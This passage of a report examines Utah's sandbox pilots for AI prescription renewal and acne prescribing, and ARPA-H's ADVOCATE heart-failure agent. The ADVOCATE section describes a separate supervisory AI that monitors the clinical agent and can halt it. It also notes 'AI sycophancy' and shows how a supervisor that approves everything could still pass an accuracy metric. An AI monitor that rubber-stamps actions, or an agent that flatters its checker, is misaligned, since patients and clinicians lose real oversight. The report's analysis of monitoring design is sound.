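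The disagreements seem to have been mostly minor. Doctronic rated those it had reported by the third month as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Early caution is also a good sign in a system like this. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, while the office told TechTarget's readers, through its data sheet, that it was in no hurry for that to happen. A retuned system might make different mistakes from the one the doctors reviewed, and the agreement doesn't require Doctronic to return to phase one after an update.

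### The demand for a suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that each renewal requires a new clinical assessment, because the patient may need a different dose or have developed side effects. Without one, patients could stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

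The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They said the office could change or cancel the pilot if the AI missed its safety benchmarks. They also complained that the letter, which 11 of the board's 14 members had signed, hadn't come out of a public meeting.

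The doctor's approval in phase one was a good reason not to stop the pilot that week. But that doesn't resolve the board's objection to the later phases, in which the doctor would review prescriptions after they were issued or not at all. The agreement also sets no pass marks for the safety benchmarks, so it isn't clear what missing one would mean.

The board may view ordinary renewals too favorably. In its memorandum, the office describes doctors working through queues of requests and spending little time on each. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber, and telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they can't see. Doctronic's founders argue similarly in a blog post that "the status quo is the biggest risk", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down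 Doctronic*.

The office accepts that the comparison has limits, because a pharmacist may know the customer and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, while a text-based AI can do neither. It also accepts that a patient's history matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers. The best way to settle the argument would be to compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renew their prescriptions in the usual way, but the agreement doesn't provide for a comparison group.

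Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the board in May. It worries that doctors who supervise AI will come under pressure to approve its output quickly, so that their review becomes a rubber stamp. It asked the office to adopt five principles:

- A licensed clinician who has meaningfully considered the patient's circumstances should be accountable for every renewal.
- Companies should document when doctors override the AI.
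- Patients should know that AI is involved and how far a doctor reviews its work.
- Companies should keep records that would allow an investigation.
- State boards should coordinate with federal regulators.

The agreement already covers part of this list by requiring Doctronic to disclose its use of AI, log decisions and report how often doctors agree with the AI. The real dispute is over the first principle, which would rule out phase three however well the AI performed, because no clinician would consider most of the patients individually. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board in June to ask for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

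### What the legal scholars say

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, is more sympathetic. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) argues that the pilot deserves careful analysis rather than outright dismissal. Many patients struggle to see a doctor, many long-term prescriptions change little over the years, and doctors who renew them by email do the work unpaid. But according to TechTarget, she finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures someone. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. The state has since listed Mello among its healthcare AI advisers.

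Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen are more doubtful in an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They accept that autonomous renewal may have benefits in "narrowly defined clinical contexts", according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*. But in a passage included in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, they question whether the pilot addresses a clinically meaningful problem.

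The state and the company both justify the pilot partly with an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicine as prescribed. People stop taking drugs for many reasons, including side effects and forgetfulness, which quicker renewals don't fix. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, and he included people who can't afford the drug. Faster renewals could therefore probably prevent only a small fraction of the 125,000 deaths. The office's early update reported no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and support in several languages.

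The other legal problem is that Utah can waive its own rules but not the FDA's. Public Citizen cites both Mello and Gerke's group for the view that prescribing software probably counts as a medical device. Becker's Hospital Review reported that in January the FDA declined to comment and said the matter was outside its remit. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that by July the agency had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. Gerke warned through the Illinois News Bureau that if the FDA ignores the issue, patients and clinicians could be left "without safety guarantees".

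### What the state changed

In response to the criticism, the office considered making access to a patient's health record compulsory, according to its memorandum of 6 May. It decided against this because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the rule would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients, on their first or second visit, to share their records or have a free video appointment, and document the reason if they decline.

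This compromise is reasonable for allergy tablets but less so for a blood thinner. The office seems to have recognised this, because it also proposed stricter rules for particular drugs.

| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove it from the list, along with similar drugs |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting drugs and planned procedures before every refill, and escalate any "yes"; start with a 30-day supply; require a doctor's visit at about day 90, a doctor's review twice a year and current blood tests |
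| Prednisone and similar steroids | No autonomous renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a doctor's visit at day 60 and every three months afterwards |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90 |

These proposals are much closer to a protocol than anything in the original agreement. A rule that blocks apixaban unless a current blood test is on file doesn't depend on the AI's judgement or the patient's memory, but it does require Doctronic to obtain the result.

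The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that there was a doctor–patient relationship, and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. For someone paying $4 per renewal, the limit would be $200. For renewals, the office proposed deleting the first two provisions and lifting the limit. According to the FAQ, companies in the programme may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and they must have malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure.

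Doctronic's list no longer includes flecainide or butalbital, a barbiturate that was listed as part of a combination pill for headaches. The FAQ doesn't list the safeguards for blood thinners, steroids and chlorthalidone among the changes to the contract, and the slides for the medical board mention only "clarification of process on certain drugs". It is therefore uncertain whether those safeguards are binding.

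The office has also given doctors a larger role in assessing new proposals. The medical board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the office, and outside evaluators will vet future applications.

### After the first year

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after it began, and no later report has described a move to phase two. This is probably due to the tougher rule on drug groups as well as caution, and it means the pilot's first year may have produced no evidence about how the AI performs without prior review.

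The agreement's 12 months ended in October 2026. Doctronic could ask for one extension of up to 12 months, and according to the FAQ, the office decides whether the agreement continues. As of early December 2026, the state doesn't appear to have announced whether it extended the agreement. Without an extension, Doctronic owed the office a final report by about 23 November, covering any injuries, complaints and lawsuits. With an extension, that report might not be due until late 2027. No final report appears to be public.

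### Legion Health and August AI

Legion Health's pilot covers only maintenance drugs for mental health, such as SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the AI can't start a drug, change a dose, or renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or controlled substances. It must hand the patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks.

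This agreement also has the numbers that Doctronic's lacks.

| | Doctronic, as signed | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor reviews each case first | First 250 patients | First 250 requests |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure | More than 98% |
| Doctor reviews each case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure | More than 99% |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month |

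Legion's AI can therefore disagree with the doctors on at most four of the first 250 requests and nine of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of that standard, and even its 97% after a second review would not meet it. The state thus applies different standards to the same drugs, since Doctronic's list also includes SSRIs such as sertraline and fluoxetine. Doctronic's AI isn't necessarily worse than Legion's, because the two companies may count disagreements differently.

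The office announced on 5 October 2026 that it had approved a third renewal pilot, by August AI. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a system much like Doctronic's, for stable adults who take maintenance drugs. It checks the patient's identity and Surescripts record, screens for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts, and authorises 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Clinicians will at first review refills before they are issued, and in later phases will review them afterwards. All three companies can only continue treatment that a clinician has already started, whereas Nolla Health, which the office approved at the same time as August AI, can issue new prescriptions for acne.

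## First prescriptions for acne in Utah

On 5 October 2026, the New York company Nolla Health began offering adults in Utah an app that can prescribe a drug they have never taken. In the state's renewal pilots, such as Doctronic's, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. Nolla's software does both, but only for mild to moderate acne and only with topical drugs. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports the company's claim that no other US state regulator has authorised AI to issue initial prescriptions.

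Nolla Health (2026) already had patients in more than 40 states before the pilot. Until then, a clinician signed every prescription before it went out, the company's chief executive, Luis Wenus, said in a video quoted in The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*. Utah's agreement lets the company phase out that signature.

### From face scan to prescription

Suppose a 24-year-old woman in southern Utah has had acne on her cheeks for a year. She pays $4.99 for a month's subscription, verifies her identity, consents and answers questions about her medical history. She then scans her face from five angles. The whole process takes 10 to 15 minutes.

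The software rates how oily her skin is and scores her acne from clear to severe, according to HealthDay (2026). The score uses the Investigator Global Assessment, a scale on which doctors usually grade acne from 0 (clear) to 4 (severe). The software then checks for "hard stops", which are conditions that block a prescription or send the case to a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists these in its FAQ:

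- age under 18
- a severity score above 3.5, or acne with deep nodules and cysts
- pregnancy or breastfeeding
- organ impairment, or another known reason to avoid the drugs

A weakened immune system also rules patients out, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

If nothing rules the woman out, the software picks one of several treatment pathways that physicians have approved. The pathways use eight topical drugs, including azelaic acid, the antibiotic clindamycin, and tretinoin, which helps to unblock pores. The software can't prescribe pills or devise its own treatments, but it can order compounded products, which a pharmacy mixes for each patient. If its confidence is too low to recommend a treatment, it refers her to a physician, according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*.

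Her prescription names an overseeing physician and has a label showing that AI initiated it. She then has weekly check-ins through the app. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that patients who don't get the results they want are "bumped up" to a clinician. She can also message a physician at any time at no extra charge.

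This resembles the Stanford insulin software, in which people set the limits and the program worked within them. The insulin software started from a glucose meter reading, whereas Nolla's has to produce its own number from photographs. If it gives a score of 3.4 to a face that a dermatologist would call severe, the hard stop won't work. Redness is also harder to see on dark skin, which could make the score less accurate. Unlike NICE's guidance on DERM, the safeguards in Utah's FAQ don't mention skin colour.

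Most of the other hard stops depend on the patient's answers. A photograph of the face cannot show pregnancy, for example, and the patient may not know she is pregnant.

### How the drugs compare with the acne guideline

The drugs are conventional. The American Academy of Dermatology's 2024 guideline strongly recommends topical retinoids, such as tretinoin, and topical antibiotics. It gives azelaic acid a weaker, conditional recommendation.

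The guideline also favours combining products that work in different ways, and it advises against using a topical antibiotic alone because bacteria can become resistant. A prescription for clindamycin alone would therefore depart from the guideline, even though the drug is permitted. A pathway that always paired it with benzoyl peroxide, which patients can buy without a prescription, would avoid this problem.

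The bigger gap is for patients who need more than a cream. The guideline recommends isotretinoin, a powerful oral drug, for severe acne and also for acne that leaves scars, causes serious distress or doesn't respond to standard treatment. Suppose the 24-year-old scores 3, or moderate, but already has scars. Under the guideline, she would be a candidate for isotretinoin, which Nolla's AI can't prescribe. If the software uses only the score, she will get a cream. She might also have bad acne on her back, which a face scan doesn't show.

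So the short drug list makes it unlikely that the AI will poison anyone, but it may leave some patients undertreated. The weekly check-ins should eventually catch many of these cases, but a couple of months on the wrong treatment can do permanent damage to someone whose acne is scarring.

### The three stages

| | Stage one | Stage two | Stage three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | At least 100 | About 400 more | No published limit |
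| Minimum length | Four weeks | Eight weeks | None; the pilot year ends on 5 October 2027 |
| Who checks | Two Utah-licensed physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A physician reviews at least 10% of cases each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect |
| What the AI is | Decision support | Autonomous | Autonomous |

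Sources differ on how often reviews take place in the later stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and KDXU describe daily reviews in stage two and weekly sampling in stage three. The state's FAQ and the company's post instead specify weekly reviews and then monthly samples. Holland & Knight's summary of the signed agreement gives the same 10% minimum. The reported number of patients in stage two also varies between 400 and 500, probably because some accounts include the first 100.

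To move on, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the reviewing physicians, no missed hard stops and written approval from the state. According to the company's post, there must also be no serious adverse events.

Counting missed hard stops separately is a good idea because a concordance figure gives the same weight to a doctor's preference for a stronger cream as to the discovery that the patient is pregnant. Under Utah's rule, Nolla can have a few disagreements over preference, but a single missed hard stop keeps it in stage one. As with Doctronic, though, the reviewers will probably miss anything the patient didn't mention, such as a pregnancy.

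Whether Nolla meets the 95% mark also depends on how the state combines the two physicians' reviews. If each physician agrees with the AI in 96% of cases and their objections are unrelated, both agree with it in about 92%. Nolla would pass if the state averaged the two rates and fail if it required both physicians to agree.

The minimum stage lengths would have allowed stage two to begin on 2 November and stage three on 28 December. Physicians could therefore be checking only a sample of ordinary cases for more than nine months of the pilot's first year. This is less worrying for acne than for insulin, because creams rarely do serious harm before the next monthly review. But the sample is a weak safeguard against undertreatment, because a woman who is scarring slowly and hasn't complained has about a one in ten chance of a physician reviewing her case.

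### What Utah did differently this time

Nolla was the first company to meet with the state's medical board before getting approval, according to HealthDay, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews.

That physician's independence matters because the company has close ties to others involved. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Fadul is part of the team overseeing the pilot. He also runs a medical practice whose chief medical officer provides clinical oversight for Nolla. Doctronic also used its own doctors as reviewers, but the board chose none of them.

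Nolla's agreement sets pass marks, which Doctronic's didn't when it was signed, and starts with two reviewers per prescription instead of one. Nolla must report any severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach to the state within 24 hours. Physicians then go back to approving every prescription. Neither agreement lists a software update as a trigger.

Nolla's pass mark is lower than the 98% and 99% that Utah set for Legion Health's psychiatric renewals, although a first prescription requires more decisions. The lower mark is arguably reasonable because two good dermatologists may choose different creams for the same patient, so some disagreement is harmless. A renewal, by contrast, is mostly a yes-or-no decision. A poor choice of acne cream is also easier to correct than a badly timed renewal of an antidepressant.

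### Low risk and better access

Wenus argues that acne is a safe place to start because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and some of the drugs are sold over the counter. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, also called acne "comparatively low risk" in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

They are probably right about the drugs, but diagnosing acne adds a risk that renewing a prescription mostly lacks. Rosacea can look like acne and needs different treatment. In some women, acne is a sign of a hormonal disorder, which creams don't treat. Most such mistakes would delay the right treatment rather than put the patient in hospital, so it still makes sense to try this with acne before chest pain.

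The company estimates that 100,000 people in Utah have active acne and that only about 10% ever see a dermatologist. It puts the average wait at 61 days and says 11 counties have no dermatologist. Fadul adds that dermatologists who see fewer routine acne cases would have more time for melanoma.

These figures make the need look somewhat greater than it is, because family doctors also treat acne and many people manage with products from a pharmacy. For a mild case, an ordinary telehealth visit is the fairer comparison, since a clinician could prescribe the same cream.

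The savings are also uncertain. A visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300, while the app costs about $5 a month. But compounded medicines cost about $50 a month, so a patient who uses one all year would pay roughly $660 for the app and the medicine. A cheap generic cream might work as well for some of these patients, but reviewers who judge only whether a prescription is medically acceptable may not object to the compounded medicine.

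John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, accepts that AI tools can help doctors. But he told Bloomberg that they shouldn't practise medicine autonomously, according to Entrepreneur's *Utah's Breakout Star Is an AI App That Writes Acne Prescriptions*. He told the *Los Angeles Times* that if they do, they should have to meet the same very high standards as humans, and "I don't think they can meet that burden."

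Whyte objects to autonomous practice in general, and his quoted remarks don't identify a fault in the acne protocol. Someone who agrees with him about standards could still support stage one, since it tests whether the software meets them. The disagreement starts to matter in practice at stage two, when the state has to decide whether 95% agreement on at least 100 patients is enough.

Utah has waived its own requirement for a licensed prescriber, but federal law still applies. Sara Gerke, one of the legal scholars who questioned Doctronic's pilot, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the app needs FDA review and whether an AI may issue a first prescription. A physician's name on the prescription may not settle the second question if that physician hasn't seen the case.

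### Results so far

Neither Nolla nor the state appears to have published any results from the pilot or announced a move to stage two by early December 2026. Nolla has to send the state monthly reports, which Boyd told KSL would include the number of patients and any outcomes observed.

The available evidence comes from the company's earlier work. Fadul said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's treatment recommendations in real cases. Digital Trends' *A US state just approved an AI doctor* gives the company's figure as over 97%, with only "minor adjustments" to the rest.

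This is encouraging, and the test was much larger than most of the drug trials. But as in the heart-failure pilot, agreement may be inflated if the clinicians saw the AI's recommendation before deciding. The figure also doesn't measure how many patients' skin improved. Nolla could find this out fairly easily, because patients can keep scanning their faces during treatment. A dermatologist could score a sample of the scans without knowing which came first, and a comparison group using ordinary telehealth would show how much of the improvement would have happened without the AI.

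Fadul hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13, and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. The company is also exploring birth control. Good results with acne creams would be weak evidence for any of these. For example, an untreated urinary infection can spread to the kidneys within days, so a weekly review could come too late.

### Pelvic-floor therapy and the two hospital groups

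Utah announced two other kinds of agreement on the same day as August AI's renewal pilot. One is with Expect Fitness, a telehealth company, for women with urinary incontinence, pelvic pain or pelvic-floor problems after childbirth. The AI uses a patient's questionnaire answers to assign diagnosis codes and draft a home exercise plan. Licensed physical therapists review the plans at first, and the company needs regulators' written approval to reduce that oversight. The pilot had not begun by 8 October.

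The aim is for a small number of remote therapists to treat more women. The diagnosis still matters, although exercises sound even safer than acne cream. Pelvic pain sometimes comes from muscles that are too tight, and strengthening exercises can make it worse. A therapist can feel this tightness in a physical examination, but the software has only the questionnaire.

The state also signed master agreements with two large hospital groups, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health. These cover areas such as data privacy and AI governance, and set terms for testing AI tools and reporting the findings. They don't authorise a particular AI to treat anyone, and each future pilot still needs the state's approval, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

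Margaret Busse, who heads the state's commerce department, expects most patients in Utah to encounter clinical AI through these two groups. Intermountain's chief strategy officer, Dan Liljenquist, expects up to 40% of today's healthcare providers to have retired by 2035. The hospital groups could run more informative trials than the start-ups because they hold their patients' medical records. They could check whether a patient really has healthy kidneys or a recent blood test, and whether the patient later went to the emergency department.

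## The US programme to build an autonomous heart-failure agent

The US government is paying hospital groups to run trials with full access to patients' records. Its ADVOCATE programme (Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation) aims to build an AI agent that looks after people with heart failure between appointments, partly by changing their drugs. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal agency that funds medical research, published the plan in January 2026 and announced six teams in September.

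The programme is the most detailed public plan for testing an autonomous clinical agent, but it is still only a plan. By early December 2026, none of the teams appeared to have published results from patients.

Heart failure is a good candidate for an autonomous agent because its treatment is well established but takes a lot of work. Atman Health (2026), one of the companies building an agent, reports that in major registries only about 1% of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of the four recommended drug classes. It also cites an analysis that found no practising cardiologist in 1,454 of the 3,143 US counties.

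ARPA-H also chose heart failure because mistakes can be dangerous. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, wanted a product that the FDA would clearly have authority over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. It is often unclear how regulation applies to low-risk health software. If the FDA authorises an agent for heart failure, other developers will have a much better idea of what evidence the agency expects.

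### What the agent could do alone

ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the call for applications from companies and hospitals, describes an agent that a doctor would "prescribe" to a patient. The patient could talk to it at any hour, and it would draw on their health record and on data from devices such as scales and blood pressure cuffs. Without asking a clinician, it could change existing prescriptions for heart failure, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). It would also suggest diagnoses, move appointments and give advice on diet and exercise. Warraich told a webinar that the agent should be able to do essentially everything a clinician can do over the phone, according to TechTarget's *Inside HHS's AI push*.

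It is less clear whether the agent could start a new drug on its own. The solicitation's general description includes new prescriptions, but its list of regulated functions is vaguer, referring to "managing prescription orders" and changing existing ones. ARPA-H's January launch announcement described an agent that "writes and modifies prescriptions", while the programme's current page, ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE*, mentions only adjusting medications. The difference matters in heart failure because an agent that can only adjust doses can't help a patient who has never had one of the four classes of drug.

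Urgent cases go to the human team. Each hospital group must also limit what the agent may do and require a clinician's approval in "high-risk scenarios", which the solicitation leaves the hospitals to define. The same agent could therefore raise a dose by itself in one hospital group but need a clinician's approval to do so in another.

### A second AI to check the first

ARPA-H wants to get away from prior review and plans to replace most of it with a separate supervisory AI.

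Suppose a man's home readings suggest that he could tolerate more of his beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart. The clinical agent proposes a higher dose. The supervisor reviews the patient's reports and the agent's proposal, and assesses how ill he is, how accurate and certain the agent's reasoning is, and the risks of acting and of doing nothing. It then allows the change or refers it to a clinician. If the agent's reasoning gets worse over time, the supervisor can stop it and put it into a "safe mode". The supervisor also keeps a log that the hospital and the FDA can inspect.

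The changes that the supervisor AI allows are autonomous, since no clinician approves them. Unlike a doctor who reviews a 5% sample, the supervisor checks everything, including the cases the agent didn't escalate. But it can't account for facts that neither AI has, such as a patient secretly stopping his beta-blocker.

The solicitation requires the two AIs to be developed and trained separately, partly to reduce "AI sycophancy", the tendency of models to agree too readily. Both will still use records from the same hospital groups and learn from feedback from clinicians there, so a habit common among those clinicians, such as raising doses too slowly, could end up in both AIs.

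Stanford University is building the supervisor. In its September announcement, ARPA-H describes three stages that use progressively more computing power. The first filters outliers, the second applies rules, and the third is an AI auditor that researches the case in depth and gives reasons for its verdict on each claim. If the first two stages decide which cases reach the auditor, errors that look ordinary will be the hardest to catch. For example, raising a dose of spironolactone from 25 to 50 mg is routine, but it could be dangerous if the patient's last potassium test is a year old. A rule could catch this, but someone has to write it, and the supervisor is meant to work for any disease.

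Speed could be a problem too. The supervisor has to respond within three seconds in the first year and one second in the second, which leaves little time for in-depth research. Perhaps the auditor will review some cases afterwards, or the system will hold a few changes until the auditor finishes. A ten-minute delay would hardly matter for most dose changes.

Warraich expects the supervisor to be harder to build than the clinical agent, according to Fierce Healthcare. ARPA-H hopes the FDA will formally qualify the supervisor as a tool that developers of other medical agents can use.

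### From synthetic patients to a randomised trial

| Programme month | Test | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 | The agent treats synthetic patients, and evaluators compare it with cardiologists | ARPA-H may drop teams at month 12 |
| 21 to 23 | The agent deals with human users who have health records, and evaluators compare it with cardiologists again | ARPA-H may drop more teams at month 24 |
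| 25 to 39 | Hospital groups randomise patients to the agent or usual care | Hospitals, insurers and the FDA get evidence on outcomes and costs |

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which isn't developing any of the agents, will evaluate them independently. In both of the earlier tests, an agent has to be non-inferior to cardiologists in diagnosis, treatment, empathy and reasoning. The solicitation doesn't give a non-inferiority margin for any of the four, so whether an agent passes will depend a lot on the margins the evaluators choose.

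The solicitation is also inconsistent about who takes part in the second test, referring in different places to simulated patients, "actual or simulated patients", and real users. A test using actors with invented records can show whether the agent asks about dizziness, but not whether it detects that a real patient is confused about which pills to take.

The randomised studies will measure hospital admissions for heart failure and other cardiovascular disease, visits to emergency departments and urgent care, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events. They will also measure cost, clinicians' time and whether patients take their drugs. These outcomes are much more informative than whether the agent agrees with a doctor. But part of any benefit could come simply from more frequent contact, as in the insulin trial and the British heart-failure pilot.

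The last phase lasts 15 months and hospitals have up to three months to begin, so they may have only a year to enrol patients, follow them and analyse the results. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, plans to randomise about 2,500 patients at up to 21 medical centres in Northern California. If each group had 1,250 patients, and 100 died under usual care and 90 with the agent, that would be a worthwhile improvement, but chance alone could easily produce a gap of ten. Hospital admissions are more common than deaths, so the trial is more likely to detect a difference in them.

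Kaiser's trial may not test full autonomy either. According to its description, the AI helps patients "and their treating physicians" decide on treatment, and in an earlier phase cardiologists oversee the implementation of its suggestions. If a doctor makes each decision, the agent is decision support, and a good result would be weak evidence for letting it change drugs on its own.

The developers must apply to the FDA before most of this happens. ARPA-H requires an application within 24 months of their contracts, which is when the randomised phase is due to start. The FDA may get some earlier patient data, because Tempus, another of the developers, plans a prospective study at several centres. Atman's schedule includes a single-centre study in shadow mode, in which the software makes recommendations that nobody acts on. A shadow study can expose bad recommendations, but it can't show whether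 patients do better when the software acts on good ones.

### The pass marks

| Measure | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions are appropriate, including prescription changes | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Agent's triage is appropriate | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Serious errors | Below 5% | Below 3% |
| Agent adapts to the patient's preferences | Above 90% | Above 95% |
| Supervisor assesses the agent's accuracy | Above 85% | Above 95% |
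| Supervisor assesses urgency and the risk of intervening | Above 90% | Above 97% |

Publishing these figures in advance is a strength, and Utah didn't do it for Doctronic. But the most important figure, a serious error rate of 3%, is hard to interpret because the solicitation's programme description and tables of metrics don't define a serious error or specify whether the 3% is a share of actions, conversations or patients. If it is a share of actions, an agent that took 1,000 actions would make 30 serious errors.

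A serious-error rate means something different when it is measured per patient than when it is measured per action. Suppose 1,000 patients each need 20 actions while the agent raises their drugs to the right doses. If 3% of patients experience a serious error, that is 30 people. If 3% of actions are serious errors, there are 600 errors, and each patient has about a 46% chance of at least one, assuming the errors are independent.

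The documents also leave unclear whether the 3% includes errors that the supervisor catches. The figure is in the table for the clinical agent, so it probably does. In that case, if the supervisor caught 95% of the 30 errors in 1,000 actions, one or two would reach patients. If it also wrongly stopped 5% of the other 970 actions, clinicians would have to review about 77 cases, including 49 that were fine. That seems manageable. But if the 3% counts only errors that the supervisor misses, all 30 would reach patients.

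An error that reaches a patient doesn't always cause harm. A patient might notice a wrong dose on the label and call the clinic, or take it for a week with no ill effects. The safest tools in the NOHARM study made potentially severe errors in 2.9% of cases, though those cases were harder than average. This suggests that a 3% threshold isn't unusually lax for current AI. The cardiologists' rate of serious errors in the same tests would be a useful comparison. The solicitation requires a comparison with them on treatment but doesn't tie the 3% to their error rate.

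The supervisor's pass marks have a different weakness if evaluators score accuracy as the share of correct verdicts on whether an action contains a serious error. A supervisor that approved all 1,000 actions would be right about 970 of them, so it would score 97% and pass this measure without catching any of the 30 actions with serious errors. The evaluators could fix this by setting separate pass marks for the share of bad actions it stops and the share of good ones it lets through.

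ARPA-H's tables include no pass marks for the randomised phase. The hospitals will design those studies with ARPA-H and the other teams, so they could still set a limit on deaths or serious adverse events before the first patient enrols.

### Three designs for the clinical agent

Three companies are building rival clinical agents.

| Developer | Design | Fixed rules between the language model and the patient? |
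|---|---|---|
| Atman Health | A language model talks to patients and interprets records; a rules engine makes the clinical decisions | Yes |
| UpDoc | A language model talks to patients; a rules system checks each proposed action against approved protocols | Yes |
| Tempus | An extension of Tempus's patient app, Olivia, monitors patients continuously and does a deeper analysis when something changes | Neither Tempus nor ARPA-H mentions any |

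Atman relies most heavily on fixed rules. Its engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 schedules for raising or lowering drug doses. Before proposing a drug, it checks for reasons the patient shouldn't take it, and it records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation. The same inputs always produce the same decision. Rahul Deo, Atman's chief medical officer, argues that before the system can decide alone, a physician must be able to see what it checked and why. But like UpDoc's insulin software, the engine depends on the language model to supply the right facts.

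UpDoc's agent builds on the insulin software that the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc's award is worth up to $9.2 million, and Microsoft, OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA are supporting the work (Pennic, 2026, *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*). According to ARPA-H, the rules check actions that the system has already proposed. This should stop a dangerous increase in dose but not a failure to propose a needed action, unless UpDoc also has rules that require actions. UpDoc may well have such rules, since its insulin software calculates doses from a protocol.

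Tempus is getting up to $9.5 million for an agent that manages symptoms, drugs, exercise and scheduling. The agent's short public description doesn't mention fixed rules, though it may still have them. It is also unclear what counts as a change worth analysing. Many people with heart failure are stable on doses that are too low, and an agent that waits for their readings to change could leave them on those doses unless Tempus also schedules regular drug reviews.

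Managing heart failure is a much bigger task for a rules system than dosing insulin was, because the rules have to cover several drugs that all affect the kidneys and blood pressure. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the target population also includes people with preserved ejection fraction, whose hearts pump out a normal share of their blood but don't fill properly. These people need different treatment from the patients in the British pilot, so the developers can't simply reuse the same rules.

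### The hospitals, the money and the calendar

Kaiser is one of two groups that will run the randomised studies. The other is a consortium led by the Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI) in North Carolina. It includes five large health systems with many rural patients, and the American Heart Association is a partner. Manesh Patel, who leads the project's technical work, says AI in medicine has "great promise but little proof".

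Using both groups should show whether an agent that works at Kaiser also works elsewhere. Kaiser runs its own hospitals and clinics on one records system, while the Duke consortium covers two major records systems and includes small rural clinics. A rural patient may have to drive an hour for a potassium test, so an agent that stops whenever a test is late would do little for them.

Under the solicitation, the programme lasts 39 months, with two phases of 12 months and one of 15. In September, ARPA-H announced it as a four-year programme costing $62.7 million, with up to $33.7 million in the first year. The two lengths are probably compatible, because the solicitation's chart runs into the first quarter of a fourth year. Atman was still describing a 39-month programme in September, so the work doesn't seem to have been extended.

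If the programme's schedule started in September 2026, the first formal test is due around June 2027 and the second around June 2028. The last phase would run from September 2028 to December 2029. According to Fierce Healthcare, ARPA-H had expected to choose the teams by June 2026, so the programme began about three months late.

The published maximum awards to Kaiser ($16 million), Tempus and UpDoc total $34.7 million. A developer that ARPA-H drops after a year would presumably get much less.

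ARPA-H has also changed its forecast of the savings. In January, it forecast $55 billion a year from a programme for people with heart failure and heart attack survivors. By September, it forecast $28 billion for heart failure alone. Neither announcement explains the calculation, and no AI agent has yet been shown to produce savings like these.

On 10 November, Atman Health (2026) was still building its system and preparing for FDA review. Kaiser's first phase will use existing health records, so it won't produce evidence about patients treated by an agent either.

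### Objections and replies

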